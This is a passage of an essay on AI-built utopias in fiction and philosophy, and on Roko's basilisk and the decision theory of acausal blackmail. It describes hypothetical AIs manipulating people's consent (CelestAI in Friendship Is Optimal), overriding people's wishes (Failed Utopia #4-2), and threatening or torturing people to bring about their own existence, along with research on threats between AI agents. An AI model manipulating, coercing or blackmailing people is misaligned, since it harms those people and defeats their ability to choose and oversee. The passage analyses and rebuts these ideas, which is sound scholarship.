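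A commenter who had spent two years at a Bible college objected that the Bible promises no such heaven. The last chapters of Revelation describe an end to death and pain, and a city whose gold and jewels nearly all theologians read as symbols. The hymns come earlier in the book, before the end of the world is over. Another reader replied that many Christians do picture heaven with hymns, whatever the text says. Some theologians had seen the problem long before. In the fourth century, Gregory of Nyssa taught that the soul keeps growing towards God for ever, which is much closer to Yudkowsky's own view than to the heaven he was mocking.

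Yudkowsky's first requirement was difficulty. He thought that making a life easier, like making a video game easier, does not always make it better. A good future would remove drudgery to make room for harder and more interesting work. *Fun Theory in EverQuest* tests this idea against a virtual world where people chose to spend hours at a time. The players worked in groups where everyone knew their role, and anyone who disliked a group could leave for another. They spent much of that time grinding, repeating fights to earn points and equipment. People will evidently tolerate a fair amount of drudgery if they share a goal and the work is their own.

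He also wanted people to run their own lives rather than just choose from a menu, because a machine that arranges each person's life has already done the interesting part. He still preferred the simple background rules he had imagined in 2004. He thought far superior minds should keep out of the way, since few people enjoy being minor characters in somebody else's story. He also thought more choice can make life worse. A shortcut past a challenge makes the challenge feel less real, even to people who don't use the shortcut. If a world constantly offers people an addictive pleasure, they have to resist it every time, so the more dangerous an option is, the harder it should be to reach. Such a barrier might have saved Prime Intellect's people from Caroline's trap.

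Finally, life should keep improving, in steps people can absorb. A mind that learns faster than it meets new experiences will run out of them. Becoming cleverer opens up new challenges, but people who do so too quickly lose touch with who they were. Yudkowsky wanted to correct an imbalance between pain and pleasure, though he did not insist on removing all pain. The pain a clumsy torturer can cause in thirty seconds outweighs the pleasure a skilled lover can give in thirty minutes. A person who touched a hot stove might still get a blister, but a moment's inattention would no longer put anyone in a wheelchair for life.

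Williams objected to endless growth because a growing mind needs somewhere to store what it learns. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated that people retain about two bits of information a second. If a brain could store one bit at each of its 5 × 10¹⁴ synapses, it would be full in about eight million years. After that, its owner would need a bigger brain or would have to forget things. Williams suggested gradual forgetting or periodic resets, and expected everyone to hate the idea. Forgetting may not be so bad, because people already forget most of what happens to them and still enjoy rereading a book. But someone who has forgotten nearly everything from their first eight million years has survived them only in a weak sense.

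### Nearly every value satisfied

In January 2009 Yudkowsky also published *Failed Utopia #4-2*, a short story about a machine that gets almost everything right. Stephen Grass wakes up without his old scars and meets the most beautiful woman he has ever seen. An AI in the shape of a withered old figure explains that it has moved the men to Mars and the women to Venus. It judged the sexes too badly matched to make each other really happy, so it made an ideal companion for each person, including Stephen's wife. Stephen is horrified, though the AI expects him to be happier with his new companion than he ever was at home.

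The AI's programmer had given it more than a hundred precautions, and most of them seem to have worked. It has killed nobody and it looks after everybody's health. But none of the precautions accounted for the fact that Stephen wants to be happy with his wife, rather than as happy as possible. One precaution requires the AI to die if 90 per cent of humanity wants it dead. The AI expects this to happen soon, though its death would not undo what it has done.

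Yudkowsky's *31 Laws of Fun* explains the argument behind the story. Other people are among the most complicated parts of anyone's life, and we understand them partly by feeling some of what they feel. A perfect partner would remove most of the effort of understanding someone and leave life simpler and poorer. He conceded that men's characters and women's desires do not match very well, but thought it better to change both slightly and let people work out the rest.

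Readers disagreed about how bad this future would be. Many widows would choose Venus over a world where people fall ill and die. Some readers complained that Yudkowsky had treated women only as romantic partners, since Stephen never mentions a female friend or colleague he will miss. Others replied that the arrangement is supposed to be a failure. The complaint still points to a further loss, because a machine that sorts humanity by sex also separates brothers from sisters and mothers from sons, and no ideal companion could replace them.

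### Consent that a machine has arranged

In *Friendship Is Optimal*, a 2012 novella by a writer who calls himself Iceman, Hasbro, the toy company behind *My Little Pony*, commissions an online game. According to TV Tropes, a wiki about storytelling, the game's studio builds an AI version of Princess Celestia, the ponies' ruler, whose single drive is to satisfy everybody's values, with their consent, through friendship and ponies. CelestAI, as readers call her, learns to upload people into the game, where they live as ponies among companions who suit them. She then starts persuading everyone on Earth to come.

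CelestAI can't upload people who refuse, so she works on their reasons for refusing. According to TV Tropes, she has enough understanding of human psychology and enough influence over the outside world to arrange events so that almost anyone would agree. Each person who leaves also makes staying harder, because shops and power stations lose their workers. Civilization slowly falls apart, and without CelestAI needing to threaten anyone, an offer that seemed absurd becomes the only comfortable way to live. Consent usually protects people because the person asking doesn't control everything that affects the answer, but CelestAI controls nearly all of it.

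Prime Intellect could not have done this, because Lawrence had forbidden it to predict people's behaviour from their minds. But both machines have a blind spot about intelligent life on other planets. CelestAI later takes other planets apart for materials, and the wiki's contributors wonder what happened to any intelligent beings who lived there.

Iceman meant this as horror, but some readers took it as a wish come true and had to have the horror explained to them. A post called *Friendship is Optimal*, on a forum for the Eldraeverse science-fiction series, took a middle view. It said these humans were absurdly lucky compared with most people who experiment with godlike machines, because they survive as recognisable versions of themselves, but it called for much tighter rules on consent.

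Another critic, in *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* (2023), argued that real AI looks nothing like CelestAI, since nobody gives a language model one goal that it then pursues without limit. That is a fair point about how engineers train these systems, but a system can be very persuasive without having a single goal, and the problem with the consent CelestAI obtains depends mainly on persuasion. The critic also claimed that none of these systems are agents, which looks weaker now that companies sell AI agents for long tasks.

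If everyone in Equestria is happy, it isn't obvious what they lack. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised this question in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank with electrodes in their brains, believing it was all really happening. Nozick thought most of us would refuse to use it, for three reasons. We want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. We want to be a certain sort of person, and someone in a tank is not brave or kind or anything else. We also want contact with a reality that people did not make.

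Philosophers mostly agree with him. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 77 per cent said they would not enter the machine or leaned that way, while 13 per cent leaned towards entering. But some of this reluctance may come from attachment to the life they already have. In a 2010 paper, Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine and could leave it for their real life. When he told them nothing about that life, 46 per cent chose to stay, though people who cared only about reality would have left.

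Equestria also differs from the tank in that its inhabitants know where they are, talk to other minds and make choices with consequences. In *Reality+* (2022), Chalmers argued that such virtual worlds escape most of Nozick's objection because nobody has scripted them in advance. But CelestAI comes close to scripting Equestria, because she chooses each pony's neighbours and the problems they bring. A pony who bravely helps a friend may be solving a problem that CelestAI designed to be just within the pony's reach.

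Nozick imagined another machine that fits these stories better. After proposing a machine that could transform us into the sort of people we wish to be, he added a "result machine", which would produce in the real world any result we would have brought about ourselves. He still thought something would be wrong, even though the results would be real, because the machines would be living our lives for us. Caroline makes the same complaint about Prime Intellect.

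### What to do when nothing needs doing

Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia* (2008) hardly mentions the problem. The letter is addressed to the reader by the person they might become, who has feelings and understanding far beyond any human's and struggles to describe them. This future self urges the reader to conquer death, enlarge the mind and raise people's capacity for well-being, and offers the best moments of an ordinary life as a hint of what every moment could be like. The letter is a moving argument for curing disease and depression, but it says little about how people in utopia spend their days.

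Bostrom returned to the subject at book length in *Deep Utopia* (2024), written as a week of lectures with students who interrupt. He imagined a "solved" world in which machines do every job better than people can, society is well run, and technology can change a person's body or mind in any way the person likes. He argued that many of the things people might do instead of paid work, such as hobbies, family life and self-improvement, would lose their point too. Nobody would need to exercise if a pill gave the same health and pleasant tiredness, or to study if a machine could put the knowledge straight into their brain. Even parents might wonder whether to comfort a child themselves if a robot did it better.

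He offered five defences of life in such a world. People could feel intense pleasure, and their experience could have a rich texture, full of beauty and understanding. They could do things for their own sake. They could adopt artificial purposes, as golfers do when they try to get a ball into a hole under rules that make it difficult. And they could have purposes that come from other people or from tradition, such as keeping a promise to a grandmother to tend her garden themselves, which a machine could not do for them.

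The promise is his strongest example, because it gives someone a reason to act even when no practical needs remain. The artificial purposes are less convincing. A golfer in the solved world knows that a machine could put the ball in the hole at any moment, and Yudkowsky had already warned that such shortcuts spoil a challenge even for people who refuse them. People in Bostrom's world could remedy this by altering their own minds until they cared about the game as much as a farmer cares about the harvest. Williams had also considered this, and worried that people whom machines had rewired to be content might no longer be human, or even alive.

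This worry may be overstated. Most people now get their sense of purpose from needs they never chose, such as hunger and the fear of losing their job, and few would call it freedom if somebody imposed those needs on them today. Bostrom also pointed out that hardly anyone defends illness because it gives doctors something to do. But if people can switch a purpose on, they can also switch it off on a bad day, and it is hard to see how such a purpose could sustain someone for ten thousand years.

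### How small the target is

The storytellers assume that a machine can miss paradise by a little and lose a great deal. Yudkowsky once compared human values to a telephone number, because someone who dials nine digits out of ten correctly does not reach a person who is 90 per cent like the one they wanted. In August 2025 the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation, published *Better Futures*, a series of essays that turns this idea into an argument about priorities. It starts from a simple model. Let *S* be the chance that humanity survives this century, and *F* the value of the future if it does, as a fraction of the best that people could achieve. Then

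expected value = *S* × *F*.

Suppose that *S* is 80 per cent and *F* is only 10 per cent. Making survival certain would raise the total from 8 to 10 per cent of the best possible, a gain of 2 points, while making the future as good as it could be, with the risk of extinction unchanged, would raise it to 80 per cent, a gain of 72. By this measure a mediocre future is 36 times as big a problem as extinction, although most people who worry about existential risk have concentrated on extinction.

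Much depends on whether *F* is really so low. In *No Easy Eutopia*, one of the essays, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argued that even a rich, peaceful and free society could be missing most of what matters. Many past societies kept slaves and still seemed excellent to their leading citizens. A future society might be just as wrong about animals, digital minds or how to use the resources of space. If such factors multiply, a future that gets 90 per cent of the way on each of ten factors has only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, of the possible value. At 80 per cent on each, it has about 11 per cent.

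People who put a much lower number on survival will reach the opposite conclusion. If *S* is 10 per cent and *F* is 50 per cent, then extinction is the bigger problem by nine to one. Yudkowsky, who now expects superintelligence to kill everyone unless governments stop its development, would put *S* lower still. The size of a problem also does not determine how much people can do about it. It is easier to name a step that would prevent an engineered plague than one that would make the year 5000 better.

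A more basic objection is to the scale behind MacAskill's percentages, which make sense if a galaxy full of happy people is worth billions of times as much as one happy planet. On that view, a society that settled for a contented life on Earth would have given up nearly all the value it could have had. Most people do not think like this about their own lives. Someone with good health, friends, interesting work and a few thousand years to enjoy them might feel that they had most of what paradise could give. If value has an upper limit, many futures could come close to it. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that more futures would count as nearly ideal on such views, but they argue that on some of these views few would, because even a small share of misery could count heavily against a vast and happy civilization.

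They also considered whether people would move towards the target by themselves. They thought people with more time and better advice might come to agree about morality, but were not confident of it. If people still disagreed, those who wanted different things could trade. If one group cares about filling distant galaxies with happy minds and another wants to preserve the Earth, both can have nearly everything they want. Trade works badly when groups want the same thing in incompatible forms, and worse still if some groups can gain by threatening to create what others most hate.

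MacAskill has since suggested that society should aim for "viatopia", a condition from which people could find their way to a very good future without having decided in advance what it is. This avoids handing everything to a CelestAI with one fixed idea of happiness, but it relies on people's values staying sound while they look. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in a December 2025 talk, published as *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop, San Diego*, that human values came from hard competition for survival, and that creatures with slack, meaning more than they need, tend to drift. A paradise would have more slack than any society in history. Its people might drift towards things we would admire if we understood them, or towards whatever was easiest to want.

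## Roko's basilisk: the argument of 2010 and why it fails

In July 2010 Roko, a regular contributor to LessWrong, described a machine that might harm people on purpose, for a good cause, whereas the machines in these stories mostly harm people by misunderstanding what they want. Yudkowsky deleted the post within hours, but RationalWiki, a wiki critical of what its editors see as pseudoscience, quotes the main passages in its article *Roko's basilisk*.

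Roko published the post on 23 July, a day after an essay about altruists who wanted to give all they could without neglecting the people they loved. He imagined that their cause succeeds and produces a benevolent singleton, a single AI in charge of the world. It "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors" who knew about existential risks but gave less than all their disposable income to reducing them. To precommit is to bind yourself to a choice in advance. People who foresaw the punishment would give more, and the AI would arrive sooner. About 150,000 people die every day, so an AI that could prevent those deaths might be willing to punish people cruelly if the threat made it arrive even a day sooner.

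The AI would punish people who had tried to help, perhaps making the less generous half of the donors live in hell, while those who had ignored the subject would enjoy the new world. Anyone who worked out the threat would be in more danger, because a threat can influence only someone who thinks of it. Roko granted that this was unjust, but he expected that kind of injustice from a utilitarian. If a donor died before the AI existed, the AI could punish a simulated copy, but this threatens the donor only if something like the pattern view of identity is correct.

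Roko was arguing against building such an AI, though many retellings turn his argument into an appeal for donations. He thought CEV, the plan Yudkowsky had published in 2004, might lead to these punishments if the AI also used Yudkowsky's decision theory. He wanted a design that could not use threats against people who were reducing existential risk. When another reader remarked that threats of torture would bring the Singularity Institute a mob with pitchforks sooner than money, Roko answered that he was on the mob's side. The next day he asked for a public promise that an AI built on CEV would not punish anyone in this way. His post also offered donors an escape involving a lottery ticket.

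The name "Roko's basilisk" came later. In David Langford's 1988 story "BLIT", a basilisk is an image that kills whoever looks at it. If Roko's argument worked, it would similarly be an information hazard, meaning information that can harm people by being known.

### Playing against a copy of yourself

Roko relied on an unusual view of what makes a decision rational. It starts from the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players separately choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other player gets nothing. Under causal decision theory, you should choose the act you expect to have the best effects. Both players should therefore defect, because defecting gains a player $5 if the other cooperates and $1 if the other defects.

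Now suppose the players are two copies of the same program. They will make the same move, so each will get either $10 or $1. A program that follows causal decision theory still defects, because its choice doesn't affect its copy's choice, and it gets $1.

A good enough prediction can take the place of the copy. In Newcomb's problem, which Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969, you may take a closed box alone or the closed box and an open one containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it expected you to take that box alone. The money is already there or not, so causal decision theory favours taking both. But if the predictor is right with probability *q*, then on average

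people who take one box get *q* × $1,000,000,

people who take both get (1 − *q*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000,

and the first group does better whenever *q* is above 50.05 per cent. Philosophers disagree about what to do. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 39 per cent favoured two boxes and 31 per cent one.

Following every correlation would be a mistake, though. In *Explaining Roko's Basilisk*, the blogger Siggy retells an example of Yudkowsky's in which people prone to throat abscesses tend to like chewing gum, and gum helps prevent the abscesses. Gum-chewers get more abscesses than other people, but giving up gum would only remove the protection. Yudkowsky wanted a theory under which people take one box and also chew the gum. The cases differ because the predictor works out how you reason, so your reasoning affects what you get through both the prediction and your choice, while the abscesses come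 from a bodily tendency that reasoning can't change.

Logical decision theories try to capture that difference. Yudkowsky described his version, timeless decision theory, in a paper of about 120 pages, but never supplied the full procedure. The cryptographer Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a complete plan for every situation it might meet, rather than choosing the best act once a situation arises. Under either theory, two agents who predict each other well could exchange favours without contact, called acausal trade, because each would see that the other helps only those who help in return. In March 2010, a few months before Roko's post, Stuart Armstrong pointed out on LessWrong that the same reasoning might allow acausal blackmail.

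### Alice and Bob

The earlier agent, Alice, has read the entire program of the later one, Bob. Under that program, Bob will treat her well if she leaves him a large sum of money and badly if she does not. Bob cannot send Alice a message, but she knows what he will do, so she has a reason to leave him the money even though he does not exist yet.

If Bob follows causal decision theory, Alice need not fear punishment. She can see from his code that he will treat her choice as past and won't spend resources punishing it. If he follows a logical decision theory, he may notice that Alice has in effect been running his program in her head, so that being a program that punishes makes her expect punishment. In Roko's argument, Alice is a present-day donor and Bob is the superintelligence.

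Some invented numbers show when this would be worthwhile. Suppose that a donor loses 10 units of well-being by giving everything and would lose 1,000 by being punished. The AI measures its own results in lives. One donor's money brings it into existence a minute sooner, which saves about 100 lives if 150,000 people die each day. Punishing one person is equivalent to losing 20 lives, partly because it uses computing power and partly because a benevolent machine has to count the victim's suffering as a loss.

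| What happens | Donor's result | AI's result |
|---|---|---|
| The donor keeps the money, and the AI decides afterwards to let it go | 0 | 0 |
| The AI has committed to punishing, and the donor gives | −10 | +100 |
| The AI has committed to punishing, and the donor refuses | −1,000 | −20 |
| The AI foresees that donors refuse, and commits to nothing | 0 | 0 |

An AI that decides after the fact can choose between losing 20 and losing nothing, so it spares the donor. If it commits to a policy and donors yield, it gains 100 and never has to punish anyone. If donors refuse every threat, the commitment only costs it 20, and it does better without one. If a fraction *y* of donors yield and the AI cannot tell them apart, the policy pays when

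*y* × 100 > (1 − *y*) × 20,

which means when more than one donor in six yields.

The AI would punish only the people who defied its threat. If it could predict each person perfectly, it would threaten only those who were going to give in, and it would have no one to punish. It would punish people only if it misjudged them or threatened whole groups at once.

If the donor's sacrifice is 10 units and the punishment is 1,000, giving makes sense only if the chance of punishment is above 1 per cent. A few months later Roko mentioned odds of about one in 500, which would make the expected harm 2 units, too little to justify the sacrifice. But at the same odds, a punishment of a million units has an expected harm of 2,000. As with Pascal's wager, somebody can always offset low odds by making the threat worse, so it matters whether there is any reason to expect the punishment at all.

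### Punishing too late

Readers on LessWrong objected at once that the AI would gain nothing by carrying out its threat. By the time it could torture anyone, people would already have donated or not, and torture would only use up resources. Under causal decision theory, this objection is as close to a proof as anything in the debate. An AI that still had living opponents might frighten them by punishing past offenders, but a singleton would have no opponents it needed to deter.

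Anyone who would cooperate with a copy of themselves in the prisoner's dilemma needs a different reason to reject the basilisk. Yudkowsky admitted in a 2014 Reddit reply that most challenges to mutual defection also undermine the first, obvious reason why the basilisk would fail.

Even so, an AI that starts out following causal decision theory might never come to care about 2010. It could see an advantage in rebuilding itself to keep acausal bargains, because other agents would then predict that it keeps them. But the rebuilding can influence only predictions made afterwards. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, an undated post that disputes the usual objections, responds to this point, which a LessWrong user called Tailcalled had raised. It answers that the limit applies only if "useful" means useful through its effects. That is true, but the answer assumes that the AI already reasons acausally,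 which Tailcalled doubted.

### A threat that nobody can check

Alice had read Bob's program, but no donor has ever read the superintelligence's program, because it does not exist. A donor can only imagine the AI, starting from a blog post. What the donor imagines does not depend on what the AI eventually decides, so the AI cannot raise any more money by actually being vengeful. In 2014 Yudkowsky wrote that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to get themselves blackmailed in this way even if they tried.

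Mathematicians have proved that programs can cooperate without trust, but only if they know a great deal about each other. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) traces this work back to Moshe Tennenholtz, who showed in 2004 that two programs can safely cooperate in a single round if each can read the other's code. The early programs cooperated only with exact copies of themselves, so a trivial difference in how the code was written would prevent cooperation. In 2014 Mihaly Barasz and his colleagues described a program that cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Löb's theorem, which concerns what a formal system can prove about its own proofs, implies that two such programs can cooperate even if different people wrote them. A person has no comparable way to prove anything about an AI that nobody has designed.

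The same ignorance gives the AI a reason to bluff, because it does best if people believe in the punishment and it never has to carry it out. If half of all potential donors give, a real punisher gains an average of 50 per potential donor from the gifts and loses 10 by punishing those who refuse, for a net gain of 40, while a bluffer keeps the full 50. Potential donors would ignore a bluffer if they could identify one, but they would need to see the AI's code to do so.

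This seems to me the most damaging objection, because it depends on neither the courage of donors nor an unfinished theory. It is still not a proof, since nobody has defined exactly how good a model of the other agent has to be.

*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* replaces the benevolent AI with any superintelligence whose goals depend on its own existence. It suggests that such a machine could simulate average minds having the same frightening thoughts, without reconstructing particular people, and that the thoughts are simple enough for humans and machines to arrive at separately. The post cites as evidence the many people whom the argument still disturbs. But they would be just as disturbed if no AI ever punished anyone.

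The post also raises the fear that superintelligences might agree on norms against exploiting one another, but that humans are too simple to count as parties to them. If so, humans may also be too simple to respond to an acausal threat in the way that would make it worth making.

### Refusing as a policy

Even if the AI and people could predict each other, donors could protect themselves by being people who never give in. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a researcher at the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, work through a case they call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has a program that would publish a secret, costing her and her victim, Fiona, $1 million each. Once the program is running, only a payment of $1,000 from Fiona can stop it. The blackmailer predicts Fiona perfectly and starts the program only if she expects Fiona to pay.

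Fiona has received a blackmail letter. Paying the $1,000 looks like an easy choice, since refusing would cost her $1 million. Under functional decision theory, another of the logical decision theories, she should ask what would happen if her decision procedure refused. The blackmailer would have foreseen the refusal and never sent the letter, so Fiona refuses.

The case for refusing depends heavily on perfect prediction. If the blackmailer misjudges people with probability *e*, a policy of refusing costs Fiona *e* × $1,000,000 on average, while a policy of paying costs her (1 − *e*) × $1,000. Refusing is cheaper only if the blackmailer is wrong less than once in 1,001 cases. For the donor in the earlier example, the limit is about 1 per cent.

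Causal decision theory makes Bob harmless as a blackmailer, but it would also make him easy to blackmail. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), Soares and Benja Fallenstein describe retro blackmail, in which a researcher predicts an AI's behaviour from an old copy of its code. The AI has a chance to rewrite itself to refuse all such demands. If it follows causal decision theory, it will not do so, because rewriting itself now cannot change the old copy, and the researcher will go ahead with the blackmail.

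Yudkowsky's first comment on Roko's post appealed to a general rule that one should accept every beneficial acausal trade and ignore every attempt at acausal blackmail. He thought the rule should be obvious even before anybody could prove it, and nobody has proved it since. Functional decision theory requires working out what would follow if a procedure gave a different answer from the one it actually gives, and there is no general method for doing that. Nobody has formally shown that logical decision theories give in to blackmail either.

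One difficulty is that the blackmailer can be stubborn too. Bob might resolve to punish refusers even if he gains nothing by it, hoping that Alice will foresee this and give up her own resolution. Each then has a reason to commit first, a situation decision theorists call a commitment race, though it is unclear what "first" means between agents who never meet. It is also difficult to separate threats from offers. Bob could describe his demand as an offer to spare Alice in return for a donation, so a rule against blackmail has to specify how he would have treated her if he had nothing to gain from her response.

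Yudkowsky later suggested an answer to commitment races, using the ultimatum game. Two people can share $10 if they agree on a division, and otherwise get nothing. You think $5 each is fair, but the other player insists on $6. Yudkowsky would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6, so that the other player expects slightly less than

$6 × 5/6 = $5

and gains nothing by being greedy. In general, if the fair share is *f* and the demand is *d*, you agree with a probability just under *f*/*d*. It makes no difference how early or how solemnly the other player committed to the demand.

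If someone demands $6, following the rule gets you about $3.33 on average, less than the $4 you would get by giving in. But two people with slightly different ideas of fairness will still reach a deal most of the time, which they would not if each flatly refused anything below their own figure.

Yudkowsky did not write this about Roko's post, but the rule easily extends to it. A donor owes the AI nothing for not torturing them, so the fair payment is zero and the chance of paying should also be zero. Even a donor who might give in would be safe from an AI that understood the numbers, because in the example above the threat loses money as long as the chance of giving in stays below one in six.

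People, unlike idealised agents, are also not bound to a decision theory. As RationalWiki points out, someone who finds that theirs leads to giving in to imaginary blackmailers can stop using it.

### Rival machines and unlikely chains

Roko picked one AI out of a vast number of possible ones. In the original discussion, Yudkowsky observed that it was just as easy to imagine an AI with the opposite policy. Harlan Ellison had already written about one in "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), in which a computer hates humanity for having created it and torments the last five survivors. A machine like that might reserve its worst treatment for its donors. If *p*₁ is the chance of an AI that punishes people for keeping their money and *p*₂ the chance of one that punishes them for giving it, the donor in the example should give only if

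(*p*₁ − *p*₂) × 1,000 > 10.

Nobody has a good estimate of either number, or even knows which is larger. By 2020 Roko accepted that his argument shares this weakness with Pascal's wager.

*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* denies that the possibilities cancel out. It argues that people can learn something about a superintelligence that might appear on this planet within decades, but not about an arbitrary god. It also argues that machines good enough at acausal reasoning to compete for donors would be good enough to cooperate with one another instead. But evidence that a superintelligence is coming doesn't show whom it would punish, and machines that cooperated might just as well agree to leave people alone. The post itself considers that friendly superintelligences elsewhere in the universe might attack one that tortured its makers. If a machine expected to lose a millionth of the space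 it could reach because of this, torture would have to increase its chances of existing by at least as much to be worthwhile.

RationalWiki's article lists about a dozen further things that have to be true, including that the AI can make a close copy of you, that the copy's pain should matter to you as much as your own, and that the AI has no better use for the computing power. If ten such conditions were independent and each had a 50% chance of being true, the chance of all ten being true would be 1 in 1,024. They are not independent, and a bad enough punishment could outweigh such a small chance, but the list shows that the argument depends on many assumptions that a vivid story makes easy to miss.

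The condition that the AI can rebuild dead donors undermines its motive for punishing them. The threat was supposed to bring the AI about sooner, because people die every day that it does not exist. If it can rebuild donors accurately enough to punish them, it can presumably rebuild everyone else who died before it existed, so the delay does far less harm than Roko assumed. The AI could still punish donors who lived to see it, since that requires no copies.

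The novelist Charles Stross questioned how much any donor could matter. If machines that improve themselves eventually produce the superintelligence, people alive now would have only a very indirect part in creating it. If one donor's money brings it forward by a tenth of a second instead of a minute, the gain drops to about 0.17 lives. With the same loss from punishing, the threat then produces a net gain only if more than 99 per cent of donors yield.

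### Would a kind machine do it?

Yudkowsky's most direct answer was that a friendly AI would not torture people for failing to help it exist. He put the probability at about zero and said that if he ever expected a design to do this, he would build a different one. Most people hate torture, and an AI that acts on what humanity would want should take that into account.

CEV might still permit the torture. Yudkowsky conceded in 2004 that an extrapolated humanity might permit torture, and he declined to write in a ban. Roko asked for almost exactly that ban. If a designer can foresee the punishments and would change the design to avoid them, Roko was right to recommend the change, however poor his reasons for expecting them.

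An argument that relies on the AI's kindness also fails if the AI is unkind. But an AI that is indifferent to people would not care about the 150,000 deaths a day that Roko's singleton would use to justify its punishments. It would need another reason to want to exist sooner, and the objections about knowledge and bluffing would still apply.

### Threats between real programs

Researchers continue to study threats between AI systems, though most of this work does not concern retroactive punishment. Two programs that exist at the same time and can inspect each other resemble Alice and Bob much more than a donor and an imaginary god do. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that if AI agents can bind themselves to promises, they may also be able to make credible threats, which would help extortionists. Vojtěch Kovařík and his colleagues found in 2023 that letting agents simulate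 one another can help when distrust is the only obstacle to cooperation, but can also leave them worse off by making new threats possible.

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer took a different approach in 2022, looking for "safe Pareto improvements", changes to how agents bargain that are guaranteed to leave no party worse off. One example is a surrogate goal, which Tobias Baumann proposed in 2017. Suppose an AI agent looks after a factory for its owner. The owner makes the agent care about a worthless token as much as it cares about the factory, so that an extortionist can get the same response by threatening the token. If the agent refuses and the extortionist carries out the threat, the factory survives.

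*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) applies surrogate goals to agents built on language models. Unlike a commitment to refuse all threats, a surrogate goal does not harm the other side, and nobody has to work out who has the stronger bargaining position before adopting one. But the extortionist has to believe that the agent cares about the token, and even then has no reason to threaten it instead of the factory. The owner could provide a reason by making the agent slightly less willing to give in to threats against the factory, but this could lead to a worse outcome if an incompetent extortionist overlooks the token. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) continues the search for cases where such guarantees hold.

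## How the basilisk spread and whom it affected, 2010 to 2026

In his reply to Roko, Yudkowsky wrote "Listen to me very closely, you idiot" and continued in capital letters. He told readers not to think about distant blackmailers in enough detail to give the blackmailers a motive, and said he was banning the post partly to spare people nightmares. He deleted the post and the whole discussion within four hours, according to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*. He left a notice that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". He wrote that this would be enough reason to remove it even if nothing in it was true, "which is hopefully the case".

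The ban on the subject lasted until October 2015. Moderators periodically removed comments, and readers could discuss the post only in hints. The deleted threads contained many objections to Roko's argument, so people it had frightened found it harder to learn why it fails.

In December 2010 a user who hated the ban tried to blackmail Yudkowsky. Whenever the moderators deleted a post, the user threatened to email right-wing bloggers in the hope of prompting harmful regulation that would make the end of the world very slightly more likely. This threat had advantages over the one Roko described, because the blackmailer already existed and could see whether Yudkowsky gave in. Yudkowsky refused, which was consistent with his advice to others.

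### What outsiders made of the ban

A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added a paragraph to RationalWiki's article on LessWrong about an idea so horrible that Yudkowsky had to censor it for his readers' sanity. "Yes they really do believe that," the editor wrote, with the deletion as the only evidence. LessWrong's users could not explain on their own site what they thought, so RationalWiki remained the main source on the affair for several years. Its editors also thought Roko was promoting Yudkowsky's plans for AI, but Roko had been attacking them.

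The editors later wrote a separate article because, they say, distressed LessWrong readers kept emailing them for help. Its advice for people who know the idea is silly but are still anxious includes spending time with friends who have never heard of it, or seeing a therapist.

In July 2014, David Auerbach's Slate article "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time" brought the argument to a much larger audience. Auerbach was more careful than the RationalWiki editor. He wrote that Yudkowsky thought the idea dangerous, not that Yudkowsky expected the machine to exist. But he also claimed that at least some LessWrong members accepted all of the argument's premises, and the only evidence he gave was the ban. He repeated a friend's suggestion that believing in the basilisk might be a "referendum on autism".

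### Yudkowsky's explanation

Yudkowsky wrote on Reddit in 2014 that he had been foolish to shout at Roko. He said he did it out of shock, because Roko thought he had found an idea that would cause future AIs to torture anyone who had it, and had promptly put it on the internet. Yudkowsky said it had never occurred to him that Roko might be right about CEV. He worried that somebody might repair the argument. Since reading about it could do nobody any good, he thought even a small chance of harm was a reason to take the post down.

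Some of what he wrote in 2010 supports this. He doubted that anyone foolish enough to dwell on such blackmailers knew enough to be in danger, and he was not sure that he knew enough himself. But he also told readers that Roko had done something that "potentially gives superintelligences an increased motive to do extremely evil things", and they could reasonably conclude that he was frightened. He probably rejected Roko's version of the argument but feared that a better one might work, which goes beyond a general policy of caution.

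His reasoning also left out the effects of the deletion. For example, if 1,000 people would have read the post had he ignored it, and the row brought in 100,000, he would have multiplied any harm from the idea by a hundred. He later called removing the post "a huge mistake".

When LessWrong lifted the ban, one reader pointed out that nobody hears about censorship that works, so this case doesn't show that deletion always backfires. On Reddit, the reader noted, moderators can remove a comment without its author noticing, and most people never find out. Yudkowsky, by contrast, had deleted a post that many people had already read and had announced the deletion in capital letters.

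### From warning to joke

By 2016, many people with some connection to LessWrong had learned of the argument second-hand. That year, a LessWrong user surveyed the site's current and former readers and asked where they had come across it. About 20 per cent named Roko's post, almost the same share named RationalWiki, and the rest named Reddit, conversation, the news or other sources.

The web comic xkcd mentioned the basilisk in November 2014. In 2015 the musician Grimes included a character called Rococo Basilisk, a sort of Marie Antoinette whom an AI tortures for ever, in the video for "Flesh Without Blood". According to The Conversation, Elon Musk later thought of the same pun, looked it up, found that Grimes had already used it and contacted her. They soon became a couple, which brought the basilisk into celebrity news.

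Retellings tended to reverse Roko's conclusion that nobody should build such a machine. In a 2018 episode of the television comedy *Silicon Valley*, a programmer called Gilfoyle agrees to work on an AI because he believes the machines will punish those who did not help them. A role-playing game from the same year reversed the threat, with a being that plans to torture its makers and leave its opponents alone. This is the same idea as the rival-machine objection to Roko's argument.

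### How many people it frightened

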